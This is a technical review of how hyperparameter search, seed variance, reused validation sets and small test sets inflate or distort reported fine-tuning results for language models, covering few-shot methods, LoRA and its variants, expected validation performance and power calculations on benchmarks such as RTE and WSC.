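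A search that trains each setting once tends to favor settings whose scores vary widely across seeds. Suppose ten settings each have a true average of 72% and a standard deviation of 1 point, and ten others each have an average of 71% and a standard deviation of 3 points. The best score in the first group will be 73.5% on average, and the best in the second will be 75.6%. The search would usually choose a setting from the second group, even though its true average is lower. This would explain why the retrained teachers fell below the originals rather than just losing their lead.

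If a peak survives new seeds, the next step is to test close neighbours, again with several seeds each. Learning rates 10% to 20% above and below the peak are more informative than values twice or half as large. If the peak is a real optimum, average scores should rise towards it from at least one side. Testing the peak and four neighbours with five seeds each takes 25 trials, fewer than the 36 in GPT-BERT's basic grid. If the averages are all similar, a value in the middle of the good range is a better choice than the highest-scoring one, since it is less likely to fail on another model or dataset.

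### Rounded values and a second model

Automated searches often return very precise settings, such as a learning rate of 1.137e-5. If a model works well only at that exact value, the score was probably luck. To check for this when fine-tuning BabyLlama-2, Tastet and Timiryasov ran a separate search for each task, with 1,293 runs in all, then rounded the best settings and fine-tuned again to see whether they still worked. Rounding changes several settings slightly at once, so a single extra run tests a little of the surrounding range.

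But one trial is a weak test on a small task. Tastet and Timiryasov report the scores with the rounded settings but not the search's best scores, so readers can't tell how much the rounding lowered accuracy. On WSC, their first model scored 57.7%, below the 61.5% it could have scored by always giving the more common answer. Either the search found nothing useful on this task or the advantage disappeared afterwards. They also used seed 12 for every fine-tuning run, so they didn't measure how much scores vary between seeds.

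Their next check was to reuse the settings on other pretrained models. They submitted two versions of BabyLlama-2, tuned the settings on the first and applied them unchanged to the second:

| Task | First model, used for tuning | Second model, same settings |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | 54.7 | 61.2 |
| BoolQ | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| WSC | 57.7 | 65.4 |
| Average of all 11 scores | 69.3 | 70.2 |

If the settings had suited only the first model, the second should have done worse, but on average it did better. This is encouraging, but the second model's lead comes entirely from nine more correct answers on RTE and four more on WSC. Without those two tasks, the first model leads by 72.3 to 71.7. Both models also answered the same questions, so settings that suited those questions would still give the second model some advantage.

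Tastet and Timiryasov conclude that their choice of settings is not overfitted to a specific model or task. Their results on several checkpoints support the claim about models, at least for those of the same size. The original BabyLlama, with about a sixth as many weights, needed different settings. Tastet and Timiryasov ran a separate search for each task, so they didn't test the claim about tasks.

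### Tuning on one task and scoring on another

GPT-BERT provides some evidence on transfer between tasks. Charpentier and Samuel searched 36 configurations on CoLA and also used the best one for RTE, MRPC and MultiRC, except that they shortened training on MultiRC to save time. They ran the same search on SST-2 to choose settings for the larger datasets, including BoolQ. The search therefore added selection bias to the scores on CoLA and SST-2, but not to those on RTE and BoolQ, whose questions had no influence on the settings.

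These are the settings that the two teams chose for their models trained on 10 million words:

| Task | GPT-BERT | BabyLlama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | Learning rate 1e-4, batch size 16, 10 epochs | 1e-5, 2, 2 epochs |
| BoolQ | 1e-4, 16, 3 epochs | 2e-5, 8, 1 epoch |
| WSC | 3e-4, 32, 20 epochs | 2e-6, 1, 24 epochs |

GPT-BERT scored higher on all three tasks, but it is a different kind of model with about a tenth as many weights, so we can't tell from the scores which way of tuning is better. The settings are more informative. Charpentier and Samuel ran searches on CoLA and SST-2 for two model sizes, and all four searches ended at a learning rate of 1e-4. If the rate in each search had been picked at random from the four options, all four would match only one time in 64. The agreement suggests that these models learn well at around that rate.

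BabyLlama-2's per-task searches gave less consistent results. The chosen weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, was 10 for RTE, 0.1 for BoolQ and 0.4 for WSC. The tasks may need such different values. But if a setting has little effect, noise determines which value scores best, and the chosen values will be scattered across the range. In that case, the choice wouldn't harm the model, but the exact values wouldn't be meaningful.

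Reusing settings can lower accuracy when the tasks differ. CoLA has more than three times as many training examples as RTE, so ten epochs give it more than three times as many updates. Ten was also the highest number of epochs in the grid, and RTE might have benefited from more. Searching on RTE directly could correct for this, but the search would have only 139 questions for comparing settings. The possible selection bias of 4.0 points is probably larger than the accuracy lost by using a slightly wrong number of epochs.

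Charpentier and Samuel made an exception for WSC and searched 504 configurations on its own questions. The configurations selected for the two model sizes had the same learning rate and number of epochs but different batch sizes and warmups. With 52 questions, only 53 scores are possible, so several configurations may have tied for first, which would make some of these differences arbitrary. The agreement on learning rate is weaker evidence than on the other tasks because both searches used the same few questions.

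They transferred settings between tasks more carefully when comparing ways of pretraining GPT-BERT. For each pretrained model, they chose among 18 configurations on SST-2, then fine-tuned on MNLI with the chosen settings and averaged the results over three seeds. This allowed each model to have its own best settings without letting a lucky choice on the MNLI questions inflate its score.

### Fresh examples

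Even after all these checks, a score can still be too high if they reuse the same questions. The last check is therefore to score the chosen configuration on examples not used in the search. BabyLM entrants can set some aside from the training data before they start, as Samuel did in 2023. Holding out 500 of RTE's 2,490 training examples would give a standard error of about 2 points, which is small enough to reveal a large overestimate but too large to confirm a gain of one or two points.

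If a researcher scores several candidates on the fresh examples and keeps the best, those examples become another validation set. It is better to choose a configuration first, using new seeds and neighbouring values, and then use the fresh examples only once. This may not work for WSC, which has 554 training examples, because a test set large enough to be useful would take up a large part of the training data.

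Before capping the datasets in 2025, the BabyLM organisers fine-tuned existing models on several random subsets of about 10,000 examples. Charpentier and colleagues report that the models ranked in the same order each time, so the ranking didn't depend on which training examples were kept. The experiment didn't test whether the ranking would hold on new questions.

### Two fine-tuning seeds in a 2026 entry

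Small differences between finished models need the same scrutiny as differences between settings. Yang and colleagues used an automated research system to develop a model for the 2026 challenge. They compared a starting model with two versions that had received further pretraining. The first version practised predicting words from more distant context. The final version did so too, with an added penalty for changing the starting model's predictions on ordinary text. They fine-tuned all three with two seeds and averaged the seven GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks:

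| Model | Seed 42 | Seed 44 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 68.95 | 69.32 | +0.37 |
| Further pretraining | 68.89 | 69.35 | +0.46 |
| Further pretraining with the penalty (final version) | 69.05 | 69.63 | +0.58 |

Changing the seed changed every model's average by more than the largest gap between the models, which was 0.16 points with seed 42 and 0.31 with seed 44. If Yang and colleagues had fine-tuned the starting model with seed 44 and the final version with seed 42, the starting model would have appeared better by 0.27 points. When all the models use the same seed, the final version has the highest average with either seed, but the order of the other two changes.

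The final version came first with both seeds, which is mild evidence that it is better. If the three models were equally good and the two seeds independent, the chance of this happening would be one in nine. Its average lead over the starting model is 0.21 points, but with two seeds the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.1 to +1.5.

A less favorable comparison in the same paper comes from Yang and colleagues repeating the further pretraining with a second seed and also trying ordinary continued pretraining. With fine-tuning seed 42, the final version beat ordinary continued pretraining by 0.06 points under the first pretraining seed and lost by 0.25 under the second. So the final version keeps its lead in the table when the fine-tuning seed changes, but whether it beats the most obvious alternative depends on the pretraining seed.

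This matters little for their main result, because the fine-tuning average is only one of nine scores in the 2026 total. The final version raised the total from 42.02 to 42.25, and about three-quarters of that gain came from Global PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge that needs no fine-tuning. A seed effect of 0.58 points in the fine-tuning average moves the total by 0.06. On the leaderboard of September 8, 2026, a change of 0.06 would have been enough to reverse the order of two entries with totals of 40.94 and 40.93.

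## Few-shot and parameter-efficient methods compared again under stricter protocols

When researchers introduce a new fine-tuning method, they usually show that it scores higher than older ones. The lead may come from the method itself, or from a large validation set, a lucky checkpoint or a learning rate that happens to suit the new method. Since 2021, several groups have repeated such comparisons with the same rules for every method.

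### Validation examples as hidden supervision

In few-shot learning, a model learns a task from a handful of labelled examples, often 32 per SuperGLUE task. A common method, PET, rewrites each example as text with a gap and fine-tunes the model to fill it. For RTE, the text might be "Some ferry passengers got their money back? ___. Ice closed the harbour on Tuesday, and the ferry company refunded 340 passengers", with "Yes" or "No" in the gap. The wording around the gap is called the prompt. A later method, ADAPET, adds training signals to PET. ADAPET's published average over eight SuperGLUE tasks was 77.3, against 74.1 for PET.

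Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, objected that ADAPET's developers had used validation accuracy to choose the prompt, the stopping point and other settings. That meant using 277 labelled examples for RTE and 3,270 for BoolQ to tune a method that supposedly needs 32. Because anyone with that many labelled examples could train on them, Perez and colleagues argued that such a method should be compared with ordinary training on the training and validation examples combined. They reserved the name "true few-shot learning" for methods in which every choice relies only on the few examples provided.

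Under that rule, ADAPET was trained on four different sets of 32 examples with one fixed prompt. Cross-validation and minimum description length (explained below) were each used to choose among 16 combinations of stopping point and share of words hidden, based only on the 32 examples.

| How the setting was chosen | BoolQ | RTE | WSC | Average of eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random (mean of all 16) | 79.0 | 70.8 | 82.5 | 73.9 |
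| Cross-validation | 78.9 | 68.7 | 83.1 | 73.0 |
| Minimum description length | 76.5 | 70.4 | 82.0 | 73.4 |
| Best score on the full validation set | 80.9 | 76.7 | 86.6 | 77.2 |

Choosing with 32 examples was no better than choosing at random, and ADAPET's average fell below PET's published 74.1. The experiment shows that ADAPET's published lead depended on the validation set. It doesn't show that PET is the better method, because Perez and colleagues did not retrain PET under the same rule, and they doubt that its developers designed it without looking at validation scores either.

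The last row also contains selection bias, because the same questions were used to choose the setting and to score it. If 16 equally good models disagree on 10% of the questions, the best will score about 3.9 points above their average on WSC and 2.4 on RTE. The observed differences were 4.1 and 5.9. This is a rough estimate, since checkpoints from the same run share much of their random variation. But it suggests that the validation labels helped to find better settings on RTE, while on WSC they may have raised the score without finding better settings.

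Perez and colleagues had similar trouble choosing prompts for GPT-2 and GPT-3, which answered factual questions without fine-tuning. With five examples, both selection methods recovered only 20% to 40% of the difference between an average prompt and the best one. Using up to 40 examples did not consistently improve the results.

### Splitting 64 examples

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *FewNLU*, looked for a better way to choose settings with so few labels. They fine-tuned DeBERTa with PET on seven SuperGLUE tasks, using 64 labelled examples per task. For each configuration, they split the examples into training and validation sets four times and averaged the four validation scores. They compared several ways of splitting, including these:

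- K-fold cross-validation, here with four folds of 16 examples, trains on 48 examples in each round and validates on the remaining 16.
- Minimum description length always trains on half of the examples and divides the other half into four blocks of eight. Each round validates on the next block and trains on everything before it, so the training set grows from 32 to 56. The name comes from data compression, because a model that predicts new labels well from earlier ones could store them in a shorter message.
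- Multi-Splits, their own proposal, shuffles all 64 examples and cuts them into two halves of 32, four times over.

They judged each strategy by the test score of the configuration it selected and by the rank correlation between validation and test scores across all configurations. They also checked how much these results changed with the number of rounds.

| Strategy | Average test score | Average correlation | BoolQ correlation | RTE correlation | WSC correlation |
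|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation | 78.7 | 0.44 | −0.05 | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| Minimum description length | 77.0 | 0.37 | −0.11 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| Multi-Splits | 79.0 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.40 |

The evidence for Multi-Splits is stronger on correlation than on test scores. It led cross-validation by only 0.3 points, and with 32 labels cross-validation was ahead by 74.6 to 73.6. Multi-Splits still had the higher correlation in that setting, at 0.57 against 0.31. Zheng and colleagues attribute the higher correlation to larger validation sets, with 32 examples per round instead of 16 or eight. Multi-Splits can also add rounds without shrinking these sets, whereas adding folds to cross-validation makes them smaller.

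In the extreme case, each round validates on a single example, which gave a test score of only 63.9% and a correlation of −0.51 on RTE. The program scores each model repeatedly during training, so even a poor configuration will probably get that one example right at some point. Frequent scoring had a similar effect in another experiment. When Zheng and colleagues varied how often they scored the model on RTE, the validation scores had a standard deviation of 3.0 points, compared with only 0.5 for the test scores.

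These correlations seem to contradict Perez and colleagues, who found that a few dozen examples were almost useless for choosing settings. The results probably differ because FewNLU's search included the prompt, whereas Perez and colleagues kept ADAPET's prompt fixed and varied settings that mattered less. In a preliminary test that varied only the prompt, five prompts scored between 61.1% and 80.3% on RTE. The best beat the next by 11 points, a gap large enough to detect with a small validation set. On WSC with 32 labels, however, even FewNLU's Multi-Splits had a correlation of just 0.09.

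### What happened to the published few-shot gains

Zheng and colleagues then used Multi-Splits to compare methods on 32 labelled examples. These are some of their results with ALBERT, next to the scores from the original papers:

| Method | RTE, published | RTE, repeated | COPA, published | COPA, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PET | 69.8 | 72.8 | 95.0 | 81.8 |
| ADAPET | 76.5 | 74.3 | 89.0 | 81.8 |
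| P-tuning | 76.5 | 63.3 | 87.0 | 85.3 |
| iPET | 74.0 | 72.4 | 95.0 | 84.0 |

P-tuning learns the prompt as a set of vectors instead of words. iPET also trains on initially unlabelled examples that earlier PET models labelled. In COPA, the task is to choose the more plausible cause or effect of an event.

On RTE, ADAPET's lead over PET shrank from 6.7 points to 1.5, and P-tuning went from 6.7 points ahead of PET to 9.6 behind. On COPA, PET fell from joint first to joint last among these four. Zheng and colleagues conclude that earlier papers generally overestimated accuracy on these two tasks. However, Multi-Splits trains each model on only 16 of the 32 labelled examples, so some of the drop in absolute scores probably comes from less training data. The changes in ranking are better evidence, because every method in the repeated comparison followed the same procedure.

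ADAPET's lead over PET also depended on the pretrained model. Averaged over the seven tasks, the lead was 3.7 points with ALBERT, mostly because of one small task, CB, and 0.01 points with the larger DeBERTa.

PET still clearly beat ordinary fine-tuning with a new output layer, by 17.0 points with ALBERT and 18.9 with DeBERTa. On RTE, DeBERTa scored 49.6% with a new output layer, no better than guessing, and 79.4% with PET. As with RoBERTa on WSC, reusing the pretrained word-prediction layer probably helps, since 16 examples are too few to train a new output layer well.

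### Training only a few weights

Parameter-efficient methods keep most or all of the pretrained weights fixed and train a small number of others, usually less than 2% of the total. This saves memory, because the optimizer needs its running averages only for the weights that it trains. The main types are:

- Adapters are small two-layer networks inserted into each layer of the model. They compress a vector to fewer numbers and expand it again.
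- Prompt tuning adds trainable vectors to the input, as if the text came with a few extra invented words. Prefix tuning, a stronger version for small models, adds such vectors at every layer.
- LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains a correction to a weight matrix W. The corrected matrix is W + BA, where B and A are narrow matrices that share a small dimension r, the rank. If W is 768 by 768, it has 589,824 weights, while B and A with rank 8 have 12,288 between them.
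- BitFit adds nothing and trains only the bias terms, the constants that the network adds within each layer.

Several papers had reported that parameter-efficient methods matched or beat full fine-tuning. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Parameter-Efficient Tuning*, noted that some of these papers used the same validation set to decide when to stop training and to report the result. To measure the effect, they split RTE's validation set in half and fine-tuned RoBERTa-base 20 times with each method. They scored every model on the second half, but chose the checkpoint using either the first half or that same second half.

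| Method | Checkpoint chosen on the other half | Checkpoint chosen on the scored half | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 79.28 | 79.62 | +0.3 |
| Adapters | 76.55 | 78.42 | +1.9 |
| LoRA | 75.11 | 77.70 | +2.6 |
| BitFit | 66.76 | 68.20 | +1.4 |
| Prefix tuning | 57.84 | 67.19 | +9.4 |

The methods rank in the same order in both columns, but the gaps between them differ. LoRA is 4.2 points behind full fine-tuning with separate questions and only 1.9 points behind when the same questions serve both purposes. Reusing the questions therefore made the parameter-efficient methods look closer to full fine-tuning than they were.

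Chen and colleagues attribute prefix tuning's 9.4-point gain to leaked test information, but luck in picking checkpoints may not explain all of it. The gain was still 8.6 points when they picked checkpoints by loss, which should favor lucky accuracy scores less. The scores in the second column also had a standard deviation of 11.4 points, so some runs probably learned the task while others stayed near chance. Training stopped after ten epochs without improvement, so the choice of questions also determined how long each run trained.

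### Adapters, LoRA and full fine-tuning with separate data

For their main comparison, Chen and colleagues moved a tenth of the training data into a new validation set and used the official one only for the final score. Every method could use the same eight learning rates, from 1e-6 to 1e-2. They trained with 20 seeds on the small and medium tasks and ten on the large ones. The table gives means and standard deviations:

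| Task | Full fine-tuning | Adapters | LoRA | BitFit | Prefix tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 73.8 ± 3.2 | 73.9 ± 1.9 | 69.7 ± 7.9 | 70.7 ± 10.8 | 57.4 ± 8.0 |
| BoolQ | 78.8 ± 0.7 | 76.9 ± 0.9 | 76.9 ± 1.3 | 76.9 ± 0.8 | 75.4 ± 0.5 |
| WSC | 63.5 ± 0.0 | 63.5 ± 0.0 | 63.5 ± 0.0 | 63.5 ± 0.0 | 58.7 ± 4.7 |
| COPA | 54.7 ± 3.4 | 65.9 ± 5.4 | 66.4 ± 9.1 | 56.7 ± 3.7 | 55.4 ± 5.1 |
| Average of 12 tasks | 79.4 | 80.6 | 80.3 | 79.7 | 74.7 |

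Three of the four parameter-efficient methods have higher average scores than full fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues found that this advantage was limited to CB, COPA and WSC, the three tasks with fewer than 1,000 training examples. The WSC scores equal the majority-class score, so the advantage comes from CB and COPA, which have at most 100 test questions each. On COPA, full fine-tuning barely beat guessing, which scores 50%. Without CB and COPA, full fine-tuning leads adapters 82.8 to 82.3.

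LoRA's low average on RTE probably comes from failed runs. If three or four of the 20 runs had stayed near 53% and the rest had reached about 74%, the mean and standard deviation would be close to those in the table. In that case, a successful LoRA run is about as accurate as full fine-tuning, but a researcher who trains only once is more likely to get a failed run with LoRA.

Prefix tuning's scores fell the most under the stricter protocols. Its best runs came close to those of full fine-tuning on most tasks, but its average was far lower. Earlier papers had often reported a single run or the best of several, which would hide this difference.

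Adapters still matched full fine-tuning on RTE while training a small fraction of the weights, and their scores varied less between seeds. Chen and colleagues also report that each method becomes more stable with fewer trainable weights, but the evidence is uneven. On COPA, the standard deviation for adapters rose from 3.4 to 5.4 points as the adapters got larger, but for LoRA it stayed between 9.0 and 9.2.

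### Learning rates for LoRA and its variants

LoRA has since become the standard parameter-efficient method, and researchers have proposed dozens of variants. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) examined 64 papers on such variants and found that 46 used a fixed learning rate and only one tuned the learning rate, batch size and rank together.

Using the same learning rate for every method can favor one of them. LoRA usually starts with B at zero, so its correction BA is also zero and the model starts out unchanged. While B is zero, A gets no gradient, and learning starts slowly. PiSSA, a popular variant, fills both matrices with the strongest components of the pretrained weights and subtracts their product from W, so the model still starts out unchanged. Each update then changes the loss more, and a lower learning rate is enough. Lee and colleagues found that the loss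 curvature at the starting point was about ten times higher for PiSSA than for LoRA, and that PiSSA's best learning rate was about ten times lower.

They compared LoRA with nine variants, on models from 0.6 to 13 billion weights, and gave each method a wide range of learning rates. These are average scores over three runs of Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, on maths problems with a batch size of 64:

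| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 2e-5 | 9.1 | 13.7 |
| 2e-4 | 17.5 | 20.7 |
| 6.3e-4 | 20.5 | 19.1 |
| 1.1e-3 | 19.8 | 15.5 |

A paper that used a learning rate of 2e-5 for both methods would report that PiSSA beats LoRA by 4.6 points, a gain equal to half of LoRA's score. At 1.1e-3, LoRA would win by 4.3 points. When each method uses its best learning rate, PiSSA leads by 0.2 points, which is less than the variation between runs.

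The other comparisons had similar results. On maths with Qwen3-0.6B, all ten methods peaked within 0.84 points of each other. The largest difference in the main experiments was 2.15 points, on programming tasks at rank 4. Variants that won at one rank often lost at another. PiSSA, for example, was up to 1.7 points behind LoRA at low ranks and 0.3 ahead at the highest. Each peak is the highest test score in a sweep, so it is slightly inflated, but this should affect all the methods about equally.

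He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, ran a similar test on language understanding. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on all of GLUE, including RTE, with LoRA and many of its variants at seven learning rates from 1e-6 to 5e-3. LoRA's average score rose from 55.2 at the lowest rate to 79.7 at 1e-4. Variants with a stronger start outscored LoRA at low rates but did not exceed its peak. HiRA, which multiplies the correction by the pretrained weights, was 16.6 points behind LoRA at 1e-5 because it needs a much higher rate.

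RaSA was the only variant that clearly beat LoRA's peak, averaging 81.4 at 5e-4. It shares part of its added matrices between layers, which allows a higher rank with about the same number of trainable weights. The lead of 1.7 points is hard to interpret because He and colleagues used a single seed and reported the best of ten epochs on the scored questions. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, LoRA's accuracy on RTE had a standard deviation of 7.9 points. If both methods vary that much, RTE alone would give the difference between their nine-task averages a standard deviation of 1.2 points. RaSA also beat LoRA in He and colleagues' programming experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, but only marginally. It may have a small real advantage, and repeating the GLUE comparison with several seeds would test this fairly.

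Some variants may still outperform LoRA when both are tuned equally. LoRA-One's developers swept the learning rates and still reported a gain of about two points, but Lee and colleagues did not test it. Variants can also differ in training time and memory use. In He and colleagues' measurements on Llama-3.1-8B, RaSA took a third longer to train than LoRA but used almost the same memory. DoRA, which Lee and colleagues found to be about as accurate as LoRA, took twice as long as LoRA and needed 75% more memory, although a common memory-saving technique removed most of the extra.

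## How to report fine-tuned results reliably

Many of the misleading results described so far come from choices researchers made after seeing some of the scores, such as which checkpoint to keep, when to stop searching or which method to tune harder. Researchers can instead make these choices in advance and set aside some labelled examples that they don't use for any of them. This requires more computing and leaves less data for training, and on the smallest tasks researchers often find that the experiment can't answer their question.

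### Comparing two methods step by step

1. Set aside a test set before tuning anything. Because the official test labels are private, the simplest solution is to test on the official validation set and take new validation examples from the training data. On BoolQ, this gives 3,270 test questions, and 1,500 of the 9,427 training examples could become the validation set. On RTE, moving 277 examples leaves 2,213 for training. The cost is slightly less accurate models and scores that don't compare directly with published ones. On WSC, all versions of a sentence should stay in the same set.

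2. Calculate how small a difference the test set can detect, as in the RTE example below. Card and colleagues recommend doing this before the experiment. It takes a few minutes, and the answer may be that the task is too small.

3. Write down the search space, the number of trials and the rule for choosing a checkpoint. Selection bias grows with the number of trials, and a researcher without a fixed limit is likely to stop after a lucky score. The cost is some flexibility. If the best learning rate turns out to lie at the edge of the range, the researcher should extend the range for every method and report the change.

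4. Give every method the same budget, including the baseline. This roughly doubles the computing, because a published baseline score is no longer enough. Each method also needs a range of learning rates that suits it, as PiSSA and LoRA showed.

5. Retrain each chosen configuration with new seeds, and leave the probably inflated score from the search out of the average. Five seeds per method are a practical minimum, and the researcher should fix the number in advance and keep any failed runs.

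6. Score the retrained models on the test set once. This takes almost no computing, but it does take discipline. A researcher who changes a method in response to the test scores needs new test questions for the next version.

Comparing two methods with 20 search trials and five new seeds each takes 50 trials, and only the ten trials with new seeds count towards the result.

Equal budgets don't guarantee a fair comparison. *Show Your Work* (Dodge et al., 2019) points out that 20 trials cover a small search space better than a large one, and that past experience has already narrowed the hyperparameter ranges for popular models. When budgets differ, a win by the method with more trials may be due to the extra tuning, but if the method with fewer trials wins, giving it more would not have changed the conclusion.

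### What to publish

A reader needs the following to judge the result:

- the mean and standard deviation of the test scores, and the score for every seed;
- the number of failed runs, and the definition of failure;
- the search space, the search method and the number of trials;
- the checkpoint rule, including how often the program scored each model;
- the set of examples behind each number, and its size;
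- every model's answer to every test question.

The last item is a small file that lets other researchers run paired tests against the same models. Card and colleagues recommend releasing the fine-tuned models for the same reason.

The individual scores matter most when a run fails. Suppose that five seeds score 53.1, 70.4, 71.1, 72.2 and 72.6 on RTE. The mean is 67.9 and the standard deviation is 8.3, although no run scored within two points of that mean. Without the failed run, the mean is 71.6 and the standard deviation is 1.0. Someone who trains once can expect the lower mean on average, while someone who recognises and restarts failed runs can expect the higher one. If the paper lists all five scores, readers can calculate either.

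If none of five runs fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). It takes 59 runs without a failure to show that the rate is below 5%, which may be why Choi and colleagues repeated each of their setups 59 times.

### Expected validation performance

The mean over new seeds measures how well the chosen configuration performs, but not how much searching it took to find. To account for the search, *Show Your Work* introduced expected validation performance, which is the best validation score a researcher would get, on average, from n trials. Anyone who has run B trials can estimate it for every n up to B without further training.

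Sort the validation scores from lowest to highest, v₁ to v_B, and imagine a search that draws n of them at random. One draw is no higher than v_i with probability i/B, so all n draws are no higher with probability (i/B)ⁿ. Subtracting the same expression for the next lower score gives the probability that v_i is the best of the n. The estimate is therefore

expected best of n = Σ v_i × [ (i/B)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ ]

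where the sum runs over all B trials.

Suppose four trials on RTE scored 53, 70, 71 and 74. For n = 2, the weights are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, and the estimate is 71.0. The last column of the table uses invented test scores of 53, 70, 72 and 71 for the same four models.

| Trials (n) | Original estimate | Unbiased estimate | Test score of the selected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.0 | 67.0 | 66.5 |
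| 2 | 71.0 | 72.3 | 71.2 |
| 3 | 72.3 | 73.3 | 71.3 |
| 4 | 72.9 | 74.0 | 71.0 |

*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that the original estimate is too low on average for any n above 1. The estimate samples trials with replacement, so a simulated search with four draws misses the best of the four trials 32% of the time. The paper's unbiased version averages the best score over every set of n different trials. For n = 2, there are six pairs, and the better score is 70 in one of them, 71 in two and 74 in three, so the estimate is 72.3.

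This bias can reverse a comparison. In one of Tang and colleagues' simulations with 25 trials per model, the original estimate ranked a simple network above a recurrent one that was truly better, for n from 20 to 25. They also found that with 50 trials and n = 20, bootstrapped 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time.

An unbiased estimate can be less accurate than a biased one. When n equals B, the unbiased estimate is the highest observed score, which varies a lot from one search to the next. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, compared three estimators and found that the unbiased one had the highest variance. The original estimator had the lowest mean squared error, a measure that combines bias and variance, and the two biased estimators led to the fewest wrong conclusions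 about which of two models was better. The choice of estimator matters little when B is much larger than n, so the practical solution is to report the curve only for budgets well below the number of trials.

Such curves show when a conclusion depends on the search budget. *Show Your Work* reports that on a five-class film-review task, logistic regression had a higher expected score than a neural network when each had fewer than ten trials, but the neural network scored higher with more. The curves can also reveal unreported tuning. Matching one question-answering model's published validation score took 55 random trials on average, or 18 days on a GPU, although the original paper reported no search budget.

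The formula assumes that the trials are independent draws from one distribution. Random search and repeated seeds meet this assumption, but grid search and Bayesian optimization don't. The curve also applies only to the search space the trials were drawn from.

Expected validation performance includes selection bias, because it estimates the validation score of the best of n trials, including that trial's luck. If 20 RTE trials were equally good and any two disagreed on 10% of the questions, expected validation performance would still rise by about 2.5 points between n = 1 and n = 20.

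To see whether more searching finds better models, a researcher can keep the validation ranking and the weights but replace each validation score with that model's test score. In the table, the unbiased validation estimate rises to 74.0, while the test score of the selected model stays near 71 from two trials onwards. This calculation requires test scores for every trial, so the researcher should do it only after making every choice.

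### A comparison on RTE

Suppose that a researcher follows the six steps with two methods and tests them on RTE's 277 official validation questions. Each method has five seeds, whose scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the methods disagree on 10% of the questions. The difference between the two averages then has two sources of variance:

- from the questions, 0.10 / 277, which is 3.6 in squared percentage points;
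- from the seeds, 2² / 5 for each method, or 1.6 in total.

The standard error is √(3.6 + 1.6) = 2.3 points, so the 95% interval is ±4.5 points. A measured gain of 3 points would have an interval from −1.5 to 7.5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) adds variances in the same way for finished models that answer with some randomness.

The number of questions needed to detect a given gain follows from a standard formula, which Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, applies to language models:

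N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here δ is the true difference in accuracy, and σ² is the variance of the difference on a single question, which is close to the disagreement rate. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of a significant result (80% power). For a gain of 2 points, N is 2.80² × 0.10 / 0.02², or about 1,960 questions, which is seven times the size of RTE's validation set. Holding out that many of RTE's 2,767 labelled examples would leave only about 800 for training and validation.

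This calculation leaves out the variation between seeds. With five seeds per method, that variation alone gives the difference between methods a standard error of 1.3 points, so even with unlimited questions, the smallest gain detectable with 80% power would be 3.5 points. On RTE's hidden test set of 3,000 questions, detecting a 2-point gain would take about 45 seeds per method. At SuperGLUE's limit of six uploads a month, submitting all 90 runs would take 15 months. Fewer seeds would probably be enough in practice, because part of the 2-point standard deviation between seeds is chance variation from having only 277 questions, and it would shrink on a larger set.

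With 277 questions and five seeds, the chance of detecting a true gain of 2 points is only about 14%. A statistically significant result would also overstate the gain, because the measured gain must be at least 4.5 points, more than twice the true one, to reach significance.

The ±4.5 points depend on several assumptions:

- The questions are independent and the differences roughly normal.
- No run fails. A single failure can raise a method's standard deviation to 8 points, as in the example above.
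- The two configurations are fixed. Another search might choose different ones, and the interval doesn't include that variation.
- The 10% disagreement remains after averaging over seeds.

The last assumption makes the interval conservative, because two trials of the same method also disagree on some questions, and averaging over seeds removes much of that disagreement. If trials of the same method also disagreed on 10% of the questions, the methods would have no consistent differences on individual questions. Only the seed variance would remain, and the interval would be ±2.5 points. To check, a researcher can calculate the share of A's models that answer each question correctly, subtract B's share, and use the average square of these differences in place of 0.10.

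But the figures of 2 points and 10% are optimistic for BERT-large. Earlier experiments measured 2.5 points and 13.8%, and the same calculation with those values gives ±5.4 points.

### Published comparisons that are too small

Card and colleagues applied this kind of calculation to the hidden test sets of GLUE. They collected claims of improvement from 14 papers and compared the average claimed gain with the smallest gain that the test set could detect with 80% power:

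| Task | Test questions | Average claimed gain | Smallest gain with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 3.9 | 1.2 |

RTE's test set was large enough to detect the gains researchers were claiming in 2020, but its validation set would not have been. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the comparisons had enough statistical power. They suggest enlarging or retiring test sets that are too small to detect typical improvements. Their WNLI result applies almost equally to WSC, whose test set has 146 questions.

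Much larger benchmarks have the same problem when models' scores are close. Kotawala compared neighbouring models in the top ten of MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions. For four of the nine pairs, the test was too small to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. The count rose to six when Kotawala accounted for correlation between questions on the same subject. Detection with 80% power requires a gap of 2.80 standard errors, compared with 1.96 for ordinary significance, so a pair that falls short of this can still have a p-value below 0.05.

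Kotawala also describes an easy mistake with sample-size calculators. Many are designed for two separate groups, so a user with paired data might multiply the result by one minus the correlation between the models' answers. With three of the five tools and formulas Kotawala checked, this gives half the correct number. The adjusted figure includes the variance of only one model, but the difference between two models depends on the variance of both. For accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30, the mistake gives 515 questions instead of 1,028. Kotawala did not check how often published papers contain this error.

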